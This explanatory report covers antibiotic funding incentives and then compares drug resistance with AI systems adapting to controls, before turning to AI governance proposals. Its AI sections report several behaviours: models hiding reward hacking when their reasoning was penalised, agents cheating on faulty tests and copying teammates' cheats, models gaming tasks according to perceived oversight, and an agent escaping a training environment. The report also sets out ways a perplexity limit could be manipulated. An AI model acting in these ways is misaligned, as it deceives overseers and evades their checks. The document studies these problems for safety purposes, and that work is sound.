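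GARDP, which WHO helped set up in 2016, takes drugs through later trials and tries to make them available in poorer countries. It ran the 930-patient phase 3 trial of zoliflodacin and kept the right to sell the drug in most low- and middle-income countries. This is the clearest success of push funding so far, and it came from an organisation that did not need to make a profit.

The AMR Action Fund, which Skinner runs, buys shares in small companies instead of giving them grants. More than 20 drug companies launched it in 2020 with about $1 billion and a goal of bringing two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030. The fund can keep a company in business through its trials, but it expects other investors or governments to provide its income afterwards.

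Push funding looks cheap in the worked example, where a grant of $13 million before phase 1 would bring the project to break-even. Doing the same through later income would require an extra $38 million a year for ten years after approval. Because most candidates fail, the funder would spend about $98 million in grants for each approved drug, compared with $376 million in later payments. The grants cost less because the funder, not the investors, takes the risk and waits for the result.

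Once regulators have approved a drug, the money spent on trials is gone and only future costs matter. A company with $8 million in annual sales and $35 million in annual upkeep loses money, however generous its earlier grants were. Achaogen received about $200 million from the US government, yet patients still cannot easily get plazomicin, the antibiotic it developed.

### Subscriptions in Britain and the United States

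Pull incentives reward companies for successful drugs. CIDRAP's *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* (2019) described one early proposal, a $1 billion prize, paid over five years, for an antibiotic that met a defined health need. A subscription instead pays the company a yearly fee for access to the drug, however much doctors use. Health economists call this delinkage because it separates a company's income from the volume it sells. The company then has no reason to promote the drug, and hospitals can hold it in reserve.

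In 2022 the NHS in England signed the first such contracts that were large enough to matter to developers, with Pfizer for ceftazidime-avibactam and with the Japanese company Shionogi for cefiderocol. NICE, which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost, estimated how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) each drug would provide. One QALY is a year of life in full health. The estimate covered benefits to patients who never take the drug, such as fewer infections passed on to others. The NHS valued each QALY at £20,000 and set a maximum fee:

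annual fee = the smaller of £10 million and £20,000 × QALYs per year

NICE's committee estimated that ceftazidime-avibactam would provide about 530 QALYs a year and cefiderocol about 970. These figures implied fees of £10.6 million and £19.4 million, but fees were capped at £10 million, so both companies got that amount. The cap kept costs down, but it also meant that cefiderocol's maker was paid no more than ceftazidime-avibactam's for nearly twice the estimated benefit.

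The full assessments were too slow and expensive to repeat for every drug. When the government extended the scheme to the whole United Kingdom in 2024, it replaced them with a points system, under which a drug can earn between £5 million and £20 million a year. Companies must guarantee supply and meet standards for stewardship and clean manufacturing.

Wells and colleagues say that subscriptions make a company's income more predictable and seem to improve access. There is no evidence yet from the scheme that subscriptions lead to new drugs. Both of the first contracts went to existing antibiotics, and critics call these payments a windfall. Supporters reply that investors will believe in future payments only if they see governments make some now. But £10 million a year covers little more than a third of the cost of keeping a drug on the market, so Britain alone could not have saved Achaogen.

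The United States could pay enough by itself. Under the PASTEUR Act, the federal government would sign contracts worth $75 million to $300 million a year for up to ten years, according to *The PASTEUR Act* (2026), a summary from the office of the bill's lead sponsor, Buddy Carter. The government would subtract the drug's net revenue from each year's payment, so the contract would guarantee the company a minimum income. Until sales exceeded the guarantee, selling more would bring the company no extra money.

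The bill would provide $6 billion, enough before those deductions for two ten-year contracts at the highest rate or eight at the lowest. In the worked example, sales already exceed the lowest rate, $75 million a year, so that guarantee would leave the NPV at −$13 million. The highest rate, $300 million a year, would raise the NPV to about $58 million. The lowest rate could keep an approved drug with weak sales, such as plazomicin, on the market, but it would not be enough for a company to start developing one.

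The higher rate could overpay companies, which seldom disclose what a single drug costs them, so officials cannot easily tell whether a return is fair or excessive. Some members of Congress also feared that the health department would have too much freedom to choose which drugs get paid. The 2026 version therefore scores each drug on its novelty and its benefit to patients and public health, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. A drug that scores below a minimum gets nothing, which could exclude products like Recarbrio if Spellberg's judgment of it is right.

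Members of Congress first introduced the PASTEUR Act in 2020. They introduced it a fourth time in February 2026 (ContagionLive, 2026), but neither chamber has held a floor vote on it. Two senators have since proposed a more modest bill to help researchers recruit patients for antibiotic trials, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. The PASTEUR Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

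### The EU's exclusivity voucher

The European Union will reward companies that develop priority antibiotics with a voucher, which needs no new budget. The voucher gives one more year of protection from generic competition, and the company can use it for a different drug or sell it to another company. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026 to the wider reform of drug law that contains the voucher, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The rules take effect once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal.

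Suppose a company sells its voucher to the maker of a drug with sales of €400 million a year. If generics would have halved that spending, health services pay an extra €200 million for each year the generics are delayed. The antibiotic developer receives less than that, since the buyer will want to profit from the deal. Christine Årdal and colleagues, who have studied antibiotic incentives, criticise the voucher because society pays more than the developer gets. The cost also falls on the treatment of people with unrelated diseases.

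The final law limits the damage. Companies cannot use a voucher on a drug whose gross sales exceeded €490 million a year in the preceding four years, according to the Council of the EU's *‘Pharma package’* (2025). The European Commission may grant no more than five vouchers in 15 years, according to the law firm CMS. A company must also apply its voucher in the fifth or sixth year of the other drug's eight-year data protection, which gives makers of generics some warning. These limits also reduce the reward. With so few vouchers, a company that starts trials today cannot be sure that any will be left when it finishes.

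A voucher also provides its value all at once, and Achaogen's experience suggests that a small company could sell it, repay its investors and still have no income to keep the antibiotic on sale. The reform therefore includes a voluntary subscription model, in which member states can jointly guarantee a developer's income for several years. *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), a statement from Germany's infection research centre, DZIF, welcomes both measures and calls on the German government to start using them, but notes that their effect will depend on design, funding and scope.

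The voucher does have one advantage over a voluntary subscription, because no member state can leave the others to pay. The extra year of protection applies throughout the EU, so every state that buys the protected drug contributes. But a country's contribution depends on how much of that drug its patients need, which has little to do with its wealth or its use of antibiotics.

### Which countries pay

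A subscription in one country helps fund a drug that doctors everywhere can eventually use. This creates the volunteer's dilemma that Weldon and colleagues describe. The benefits are large enough to justify the expense. Carter's office cites a Center for Global Development estimate that spending $63 billion a year on antibiotic research and access worldwide would bring $1.7 trillion in annual benefits.

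Kevin Outterson, an American law professor who leads CARB-X, estimated in 2021 that a new antibiotic would need about $3.1 billion in pull payments worldwide over ten years, in addition to its sales. That is far more than in the worked example, because the example leaves out laboratory research, most failed projects and trials after approval. Outterson and the antibiotic developer John Rex have proposed that the G7 countries and the EU divide the bill according to the size of their economies. Based on 2023 GDP, the yearly shares for one drug would be roughly as follows.

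| Payer | Share | Yearly payment per drug |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | $153 million |
| European Union | 33% | $103 million |
| Japan | 8% | $23 million |
| United Kingdom | 6% | $19 million |
| Canada | 4% | $12 million |

By this measure, Britain's original £10 million was about two-thirds of its share, and the current maximum of £20 million is more than its share. The EU's share is about $1 billion over ten years, while a voucher would bring a developer a few hundred million euros at most. The United States has no subscription, but the largest contract under the PASTEUR bill would be about twice its share and nearly enough to pay for one drug worldwide. Other governments would then have less reason to contribute, and American opponents of the bill could fairly complain about that.

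Countries that free-ride can lose access to new drugs, however, because a company can decline to sell where it would be paid too little. Outterson, Rex and colleagues studied antibiotics approved between 2010 and 2020 and found that most were available in only three of 14 high-income countries, the United States, Britain and Sweden. Sweden guarantees the makers of certain antibiotics a small minimum income in return for prompt supply, which has improved access there at little cost. But its payments are far too small to fund research, so Sweden still relies on others to pay for new drugs.

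### Access in poorer countries

Subscriptions in rich countries pay for drugs that patients elsewhere may need more. A study led by GARDP estimated that people in eight low- and middle-income countries had about 1.5 million infections with carbapenem-resistant bacteria in 2019, and that only about 7% received a suitable antibiotic. Yet companies usually launch new antibiotics in the United States first. Cipla, which owns most rights to plazomicin, sought to sell it in India, but regulators there refused to waive a local trial.

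Governments could make payments conditional on wider access. Carter's summary of the PASTEUR Act lists duties to keep the drug available, report data on resistance and manufacture cleanly, but none to supply poorer countries. Companies have sometimes agreed separately to widen access. In 2022 Shionogi licensed GARDP to arrange cheaper production of cefiderocol for 135 countries. But a licence doesn't pay for the laboratories that identify which patients need the drug, and without that testing, wider sales could spread resistance quickly.

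Some experts cited by Wells and colleagues reject pull payments altogether because they think public money would prop up a failed business model. Governments could instead fund development directly and own the results, as GARDP partly does. This would avoid windfalls and make access easier to arrange. But governments would have to choose which candidates to back and keep funding them for a decade or more, while a pull payment costs nothing unless a drug succeeds.

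### Cheaper discovery with AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it faster to find candidate antibiotics. In August 2025, James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported using generative models to design more than 36 million molecules. The researchers made 24 of them, and seven killed bacteria. One worked against resistant gonorrhoea and another against MRSA in mice. That October, Jon Stokes of McMaster University and colleagues described enterololin, which attacks a narrow group of gut bacteria. An AI model predicted how the drug works, and laboratory tests supported the prediction. Stokes's team estimated that finding this mechanism cost about $60,000, instead of the usual $2 million.

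Such savings would reduce the pull payments that Outterson considers necessary, because his estimate includes laboratory research. But the worked example starts with a drug that is ready for human trials, so it treats discovery as free, and the project still loses $13 million. AI could help more if it picked candidates that were more likely to succeed. Raising the phase 2 success rate from 38.4% to 60% would cut the loss only to about $9 million, because more drugs would go to expensive phase 3 trials. Halving the cost of phase 3 alone would cut the loss to about $6 million.

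AI doesn't increase the number of patients who need a reserve antibiotic. Ten good drugs against carbapenem-resistant bacteria would have to share the market that Achaogen found too small for one more drug. Cheaper discovery is more useful to non-profit developers, which don't need a large market. It is also more useful to governments that pay by subscription, because a drug from a new class would score better than another variant of an old one.

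## How far AI systems adapt to controls as bacteria do

Rules and tests for AI may lose their effect, as antibiotics do, if AI systems adapt to them. Some systems already change their behaviour under a control in ways that defeat its purpose. But people decide how AI systems are trained and which ones to keep, and nobody has that power over bacteria.

### An early comparison of the two risks

*Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023), a case study for the research group AI Impacts, compares early efforts against resistance with efforts to reduce the risk from advanced AI.

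| Feature | Resistance in the 1940s | AI, as Stewart saw it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fleming's warning came at least 20 years before the problem became urgent | Similar, with a first conference on the subject in 2006 |
| Novelty | High, because one patient's use of a drug had rarely endangered others | Higher, because no superhuman system existed to study |
| Scientific concern | The experts who advised the British government were unanimous | Weaker, with 18% of machine learning experts in a 2022 survey calling AI alignment "not a real problem" or "not an important problem" |
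| Complexity of prediction | Several small steps, each fairly easy | Greater, and based on less established theory |
| Feedback | Fast in the laboratory, slow for policy | Worse, though how much worse depends on the speed of AI development |

Fleming had to foresee that bacteria would evolve, that penicillin would become plentiful, that patients would be able to take it by mouth and that they would take too little. A doctor writing in 1944 did not foresee oral penicillin. Because penicillin was hard to administer, he expected less danger of resistance than with sulphonamides, which patients could take themselves.

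The warnings worked at first, and Britain restricted penicillin sales in 1947 after consulting Fleming and three other scientists. But in 1953 Parliament let farmers add penicillin to animal feed, although members seem to have known the risk. Stewart concludes that financial incentives can undo an early success even when scientists and politicians agree about a danger.

That conclusion has held up better than some of the premises about AI. Stewart wrote that researchers could not study a superhuman intelligence in a laboratory as they could study bacteria. Whether or not any current system is superhuman, researchers can now give thousands of AI systems a rule and count how many break it. They therefore get better feedback than Stewart assumed, at least on failures they know to look for. Stewart also wrote that resistance emerges gradually, unlike the risk from AI, but milder AI failures,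 such as cheating on tests, have appeared early, much as resistant infections did in the first penicillin trials.

The survey is out of date too, because it predates most of this evidence. Even in 2023 it was weak support for the comparison, since 18% is a minority and nobody in the 1940s surveyed scientists about resistance.

### What the analogy claims

Natural selection needs variation, differences in success and some way for successful traits to persist. AI training can supply all three. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores them. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Selection also happens in the market, because companies copy and build on the models that sell.

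In both bacteria and AI systems, selection favours whatever passes a control. If a test cannot distinguish a model that follows a rule from one that only appears to, it rewards both equally. If appearing to comply is easier or brings more benefit, selection favours it over actual compliance.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, puts this in mathematical form. In the simplest version, a model holds many "beliefs", each with a true value to the world, *v*, and a score on a safety test, *a*. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of *ρ* between them. A belief counts as deceptive if it is harmful but scores well (*v* < 0 and *a* > 0). Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is:

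share = 1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*) / 2π

Even with a good test (*ρ* = 0.8), about 10% of all beliefs are harmful but still pass. Only half of all beliefs score above zero and pass, so about a fifth of those that pass are harmful. That fraction would be half with a worthless test (*ρ* = 0) and zero with a perfect one (*ρ* = 1).

Eicher then simulated generations of models in which high scorers were more likely to be copied. With the worthless test, deceptive beliefs rose from the expected 25% to 34.7% of the total, even though being harmful gave them no advantage. They spread because selection removed low-scoring beliefs and left these in place. The simulation uses random numbers instead of real models, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how often it occurs.

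### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides evidence from a real model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers look for signs of reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

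According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

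If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, those the model did not disclose roughly quadrupled, while those it did disclose fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the penalty by the words the model used would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. However, this was a single run that did not produce a public model, and the model still disclosed nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

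Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy may not be enough to prevent concealment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites a study in which models learned concealment even though only their final actions were penalised, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

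### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's own experiments tested whether cheating spreads between AI agents, models that plan and use tools with little human direction. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rule to pass.

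Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

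Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings.

This resembles the transfer of resistance genes between bacteria in one respect, because an agent can take up a solution from a neighbour without having to discover it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* draws the same parallel for future systems that might find and incorporate existing code. But a bacterium that receives a plasmid can pass it to its descendants, while the weights of Vaid's agents never changed. The effect faded as agents moved away from the original example:

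| Situation | Agents that cheated after exposure to a cheat | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, accepted cheat in view | 94% | 4% |
| New problem, same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| New problem, fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The agents also seem to have responded to permission as much as to a method. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, whereas a resistance gene works regardless of anyone's approval. In one experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%, even though there was no cheat to copy.

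The spread in these experiments is therefore closer to imitation than to gene transfer. It would become more like inheritance if developers trained later models on the accepted work, and Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting harm.

Training may also link bad behaviours, as plasmids link resistance genes, but the evidence conflicts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated ones. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that cheating carried over only partly to new settings and brought essentially no other misconduct.

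### Where AI differs from bacteria

A doctor cannot kill susceptible bacteria without giving resistant ones an advantage. AI developers have more choice, because they decide what training rewards. They can remove a penalty that encourages concealment, or reward a model for admitting that it cannot complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

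Developers can also retrain a model or withdraw it from their own servers, whereas nobody can recall a resistant strain once it has spread between hospitals. A developer that has published a model's weights is in much the same position as those hospitals. Retraining is not certain to work, since Google's penalty was itself an attempt to train shortcuts away.

AI models are also easier to test than bacteria. A patient's infection contains many slightly different cells that keep evolving after the laboratory takes its sample. But a developer can test thousands of identical copies of a model before release, and the released copies will have the same weights.

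AI may also be harder to control than bacteria because a capable system might recognise a control and adjust to it in advance, whereas a bacterium cannot foresee a drug. *Why do models task game?* found that one model's tendency to game its tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. If a model behaves well only when it expects someone to check, testing more copies of it under the same conditions will give the same misleading result.

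### Domestication or natural selection

Researchers disagree about whether developers will keep control of this selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will cause them to lose it. An AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to earn more for its owner. Companies and governments that insist on stricter limits will fall behind those that don't. Even if some developers build safe systems, less restrained systems will spread faster. AI generations could also be very short, leaving people little time to correct the trend.

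Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that this is a chain of verbal arguments and called for a formal model of the kind biologists and economists use. Eicher's simulation is a step towards one, but it models selection by safety tests rather than competition between companies.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a more fundamental objection. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but note that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, change or abandon, so AI is domesticated, and its traits will depend on what developers want. They also argue that competition need not make AI dangerous, citing aviation, which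 became safer in a competitive market where passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents.

They add that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision would be a grave danger.

One of Boudry and Friederich's supporting arguments fits bacteria badly. They say that natural selection loses force when innovations pass freely between lineages, as they do between AI companies. But bacteria also exchange genes freely, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and this has helped bacteria evolve resistance.

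Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI system could hide selfish aims from its developers. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that developers would have to miss its gradual growth over many generations. Google's experience suggests that concealment can develop without selfish aims, because the penalty directly rewarded silence. Breeders can select only for what they can observe, and Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". But Google noticed the problem, which is the kind of correction they expect from developers.

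Later work has narrowed the dispute. In a 2026 paper described in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that they warn any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape. This is the closest parallel to antibiotic resistance, but it applies only to systems that can reproduce and vary by themselves. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that the world is further from having such systems than they suggest.

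Domestication is the better description of AI systems that developers still train and copy. Hendrycks's concern still applies, because a company may prefer a system that only appears to comply if customers and regulators cannot tell the difference.

### Re-testing and replacing controls

A control on AI can therefore become less effective through use, but for a narrower reason than an antibiotic does. A test that developers use only to measure a finished model puts no selection pressure on that model. Once they train against the test, or repeatedly discard models that fail it, they favour whatever passes. Keeping some tests out of training should make them useful for longer, though choosing between models by their scores on those tests still applies some pressure.

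In Eicher's simulations, deception fell significantly without lowering the models' test scores only when the evaluators became better at recognising harm and the tests also changed in response to the models. Writing new questions will do little if graders still cannot tell whether a model is complying or only appearing to.

AI systems should also be re-tested on a different schedule from bacteria, which evolve whether or not anyone changes their treatment. A model with fixed weights does not evolve between tests, but Vaid's agents went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating when only their surroundings changed. A model therefore needs a new test when developers retrain it, give it new tools or let it work with other agents, even if it passed the last one. A permanent test written into law would miss such changes, so the law would need to give someone the authority to replace the test.

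## Who would have to agree to restrain AI, and what could be checked

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the capability of the AI systems a company may build. Developers and governments proposed several kinds of restraint in the second half of the year. Most of these proposals leave open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Proposals made in late 2026

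On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check it or how to treat a company that ignored it. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models when an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September, and said the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

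Companies may currently be unable to show that their safeguards are adequate. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. The institute's directors wrote that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. If companies applied OpenAI's rule strictly, they might have to stop at the first limit.

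Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for legislation on the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has set its own wait at 14 days and delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shorter wait may show how little restraint a company thinks it can risk alone.

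The American government already has some control over the release of AI models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order requires no licence, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration has refused to release information on the framework, The Information reported in November, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet.

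The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list of traits covers systems already in use. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

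Britain is seeking an international agreement on AI before it passes a dedicated law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

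| Proposal | Who is bound | What someone would measure | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability limits | Companies that agree | Perplexity and safeguards | None stated |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | Days before a new model helps build the next | None from outside the company |
| US pre-release framework | Companies that volunteer | Not public | None stated, but officials have forced a withdrawal |
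| Manchester Compact | Governments that sign | Not yet defined | None announced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | Developers under US law | Listed traits of a system | Prosecution, on Reason's reading |

### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is divided into *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives each correct token a probability *pᵢ*:

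perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

The measure has kept tracking progress while many ordinary tests became too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for this. The article also quotes a member of the testing group METR who prefers it to counting computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same computers.

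Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows can add a great deal of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

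In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. The analysis covered 19 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A limit would therefore slow progress by about half at most, with a 95% interval from a quarter to two-thirds. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The result could also understate how much progress would continue, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit left out.

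A company could also make its score look worse on purpose. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. More subtly, the company could train a model to treat one token in every hundred as a million times less likely than it is. Perplexity would rise by about 15%, but the model might be just as useful if those tokens were unimportant. An inspector would need secret test texts and access to the model at the end of pretraining, and would have to confirm that the company had supplied the model it uses.

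### Six differences from antibiotics

Some features of AI make restraint easier to organise than it is for antibiotics, and others make it harder.

| Feature | Antibiotics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | Millions of prescribers and farmers under nearly 200 governments | A small number of companies, mostly in two countries |
| Private gain from defecting | Often small, about 1% of the cost of a Danish pig | Potentially enormous |
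| Who bears the harm, and when | Mostly other patients, over years or decades | Potentially everyone, perhaps within a few years |
| Substitutes for the restricted activity | Vaccines, hygiene and other drugs | Existing models, and training methods that the limit leaves out |
| Ability to verify | Officials can count sales but rarely prove the purpose | Officials could count chips but not easily prove capability |
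| Leverage through trade | Import rules for meat | Control over the supply of advanced chips |

The biggest advantage in restraining AI is the small number of developers. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments could oversee them without greatly expanding their own capacity. In the livestock example, three producers would stop using the drug out of self-interest, but ten would not. AI developers are closer in number to the group of three, but most of the harm they risk would fall on people outside their companies, which weakens their incentive to stop.

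The gain from defecting, however, makes restraint harder for AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was telling investors of a potential $30 trillion market. That figure is a sales pitch, but even 1% of it would be $300 billion. Danish farmers could absorb the cost of giving up growth promoters, whereas an AI company that stops while its rivals continue might lose its business. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

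The research group EleutherAI used a model to estimate how much of the AI work that goes into building new AI might undermine human oversight. In its central estimate, the share settles at about 25%, above the danger line that the researchers somewhat arbitrarily set at 10%. In a typical bad case, the share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much as people do to building AI. The estimate is very uncertain. For example, if well-behaved AI accidentally produced uncooperative systems at half the assumed rate, the share would settle just under 10%. By comparison, resistance may take decades to make a drug useless, but researchers can already count the patients who die from resistant infections.

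If AI training were limited, users would have better substitutes than developers. Ball expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months, so users would keep benefiting for some time even if the most advanced models stopped improving. A developer that wants to stay ahead has no such alternative, so it would look for training methods that the limit does not cover, much as Danish pig farmers could stay under a limit on doses by switching to a more potent drug.

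### Counting chips

Inspectors can see data centres but not the capabilities of the AI systems inside them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many treat advanced chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium, a physical input that few suppliers can make. One, by Mauricio Baker, argues that verifying AI agreements could be as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control was, if inspectors focused on chips and developed their methods in advance.

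A rough calculation supports this for the largest training runs. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which a company could hardly hide from its electricity supplier. But Ball estimates that efficiency improves by around 400% a year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result with about 5,800 chips after one year and about 1,200 after two, so a fixed compute threshold would allow more capable models every year.

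Computing thresholds have already begun to miss capable models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have usually been too high, so a regulator would need the company's records. Ball suggests regulating companies instead of individual models, because earlier thresholds also missed models that became capable through reinforcement learning.

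Counting chips would not show how they were being used. The same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, just as the same antibiotic can be used to treat pigs or to fatten them. Hatz describes a proposal, based on a 1987 nuclear missile treaty, to make permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and a finished model can be copied without any new chips.

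Inspection also risks exposing companies' confidential information. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's perplexity figures because competitors could use them to see where the company stands, and an inspector would need to see much more than that. The problem is greater between governments. One study in Hatz's review found that nuclear powers could share complex safety technology only when they trusted each other, because each risked exposing secrets.

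### Rivalry between the United States and China

Any lasting limit would need both the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) treats their support as necessary for Britain's plan to succeed. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

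Each government has reason to fear that the other will gain from its restraint, because AI could bring military and economic advantages and neither can be sure what the other is training. If both would prefer a joint limit to a race, they face a stag hunt, and credible inspection might be enough. If either would rather win the race than share a limit, they face a commons dilemma, and an agreement would also need penalties. Nobody outside the two governments knows which description is right, and each government has an incentive to sound more willing than it is. Competition between close rivals may be especially dangerous. In a model covered by Hatz's review, work on safety can even increase the risk if it encourages the rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.

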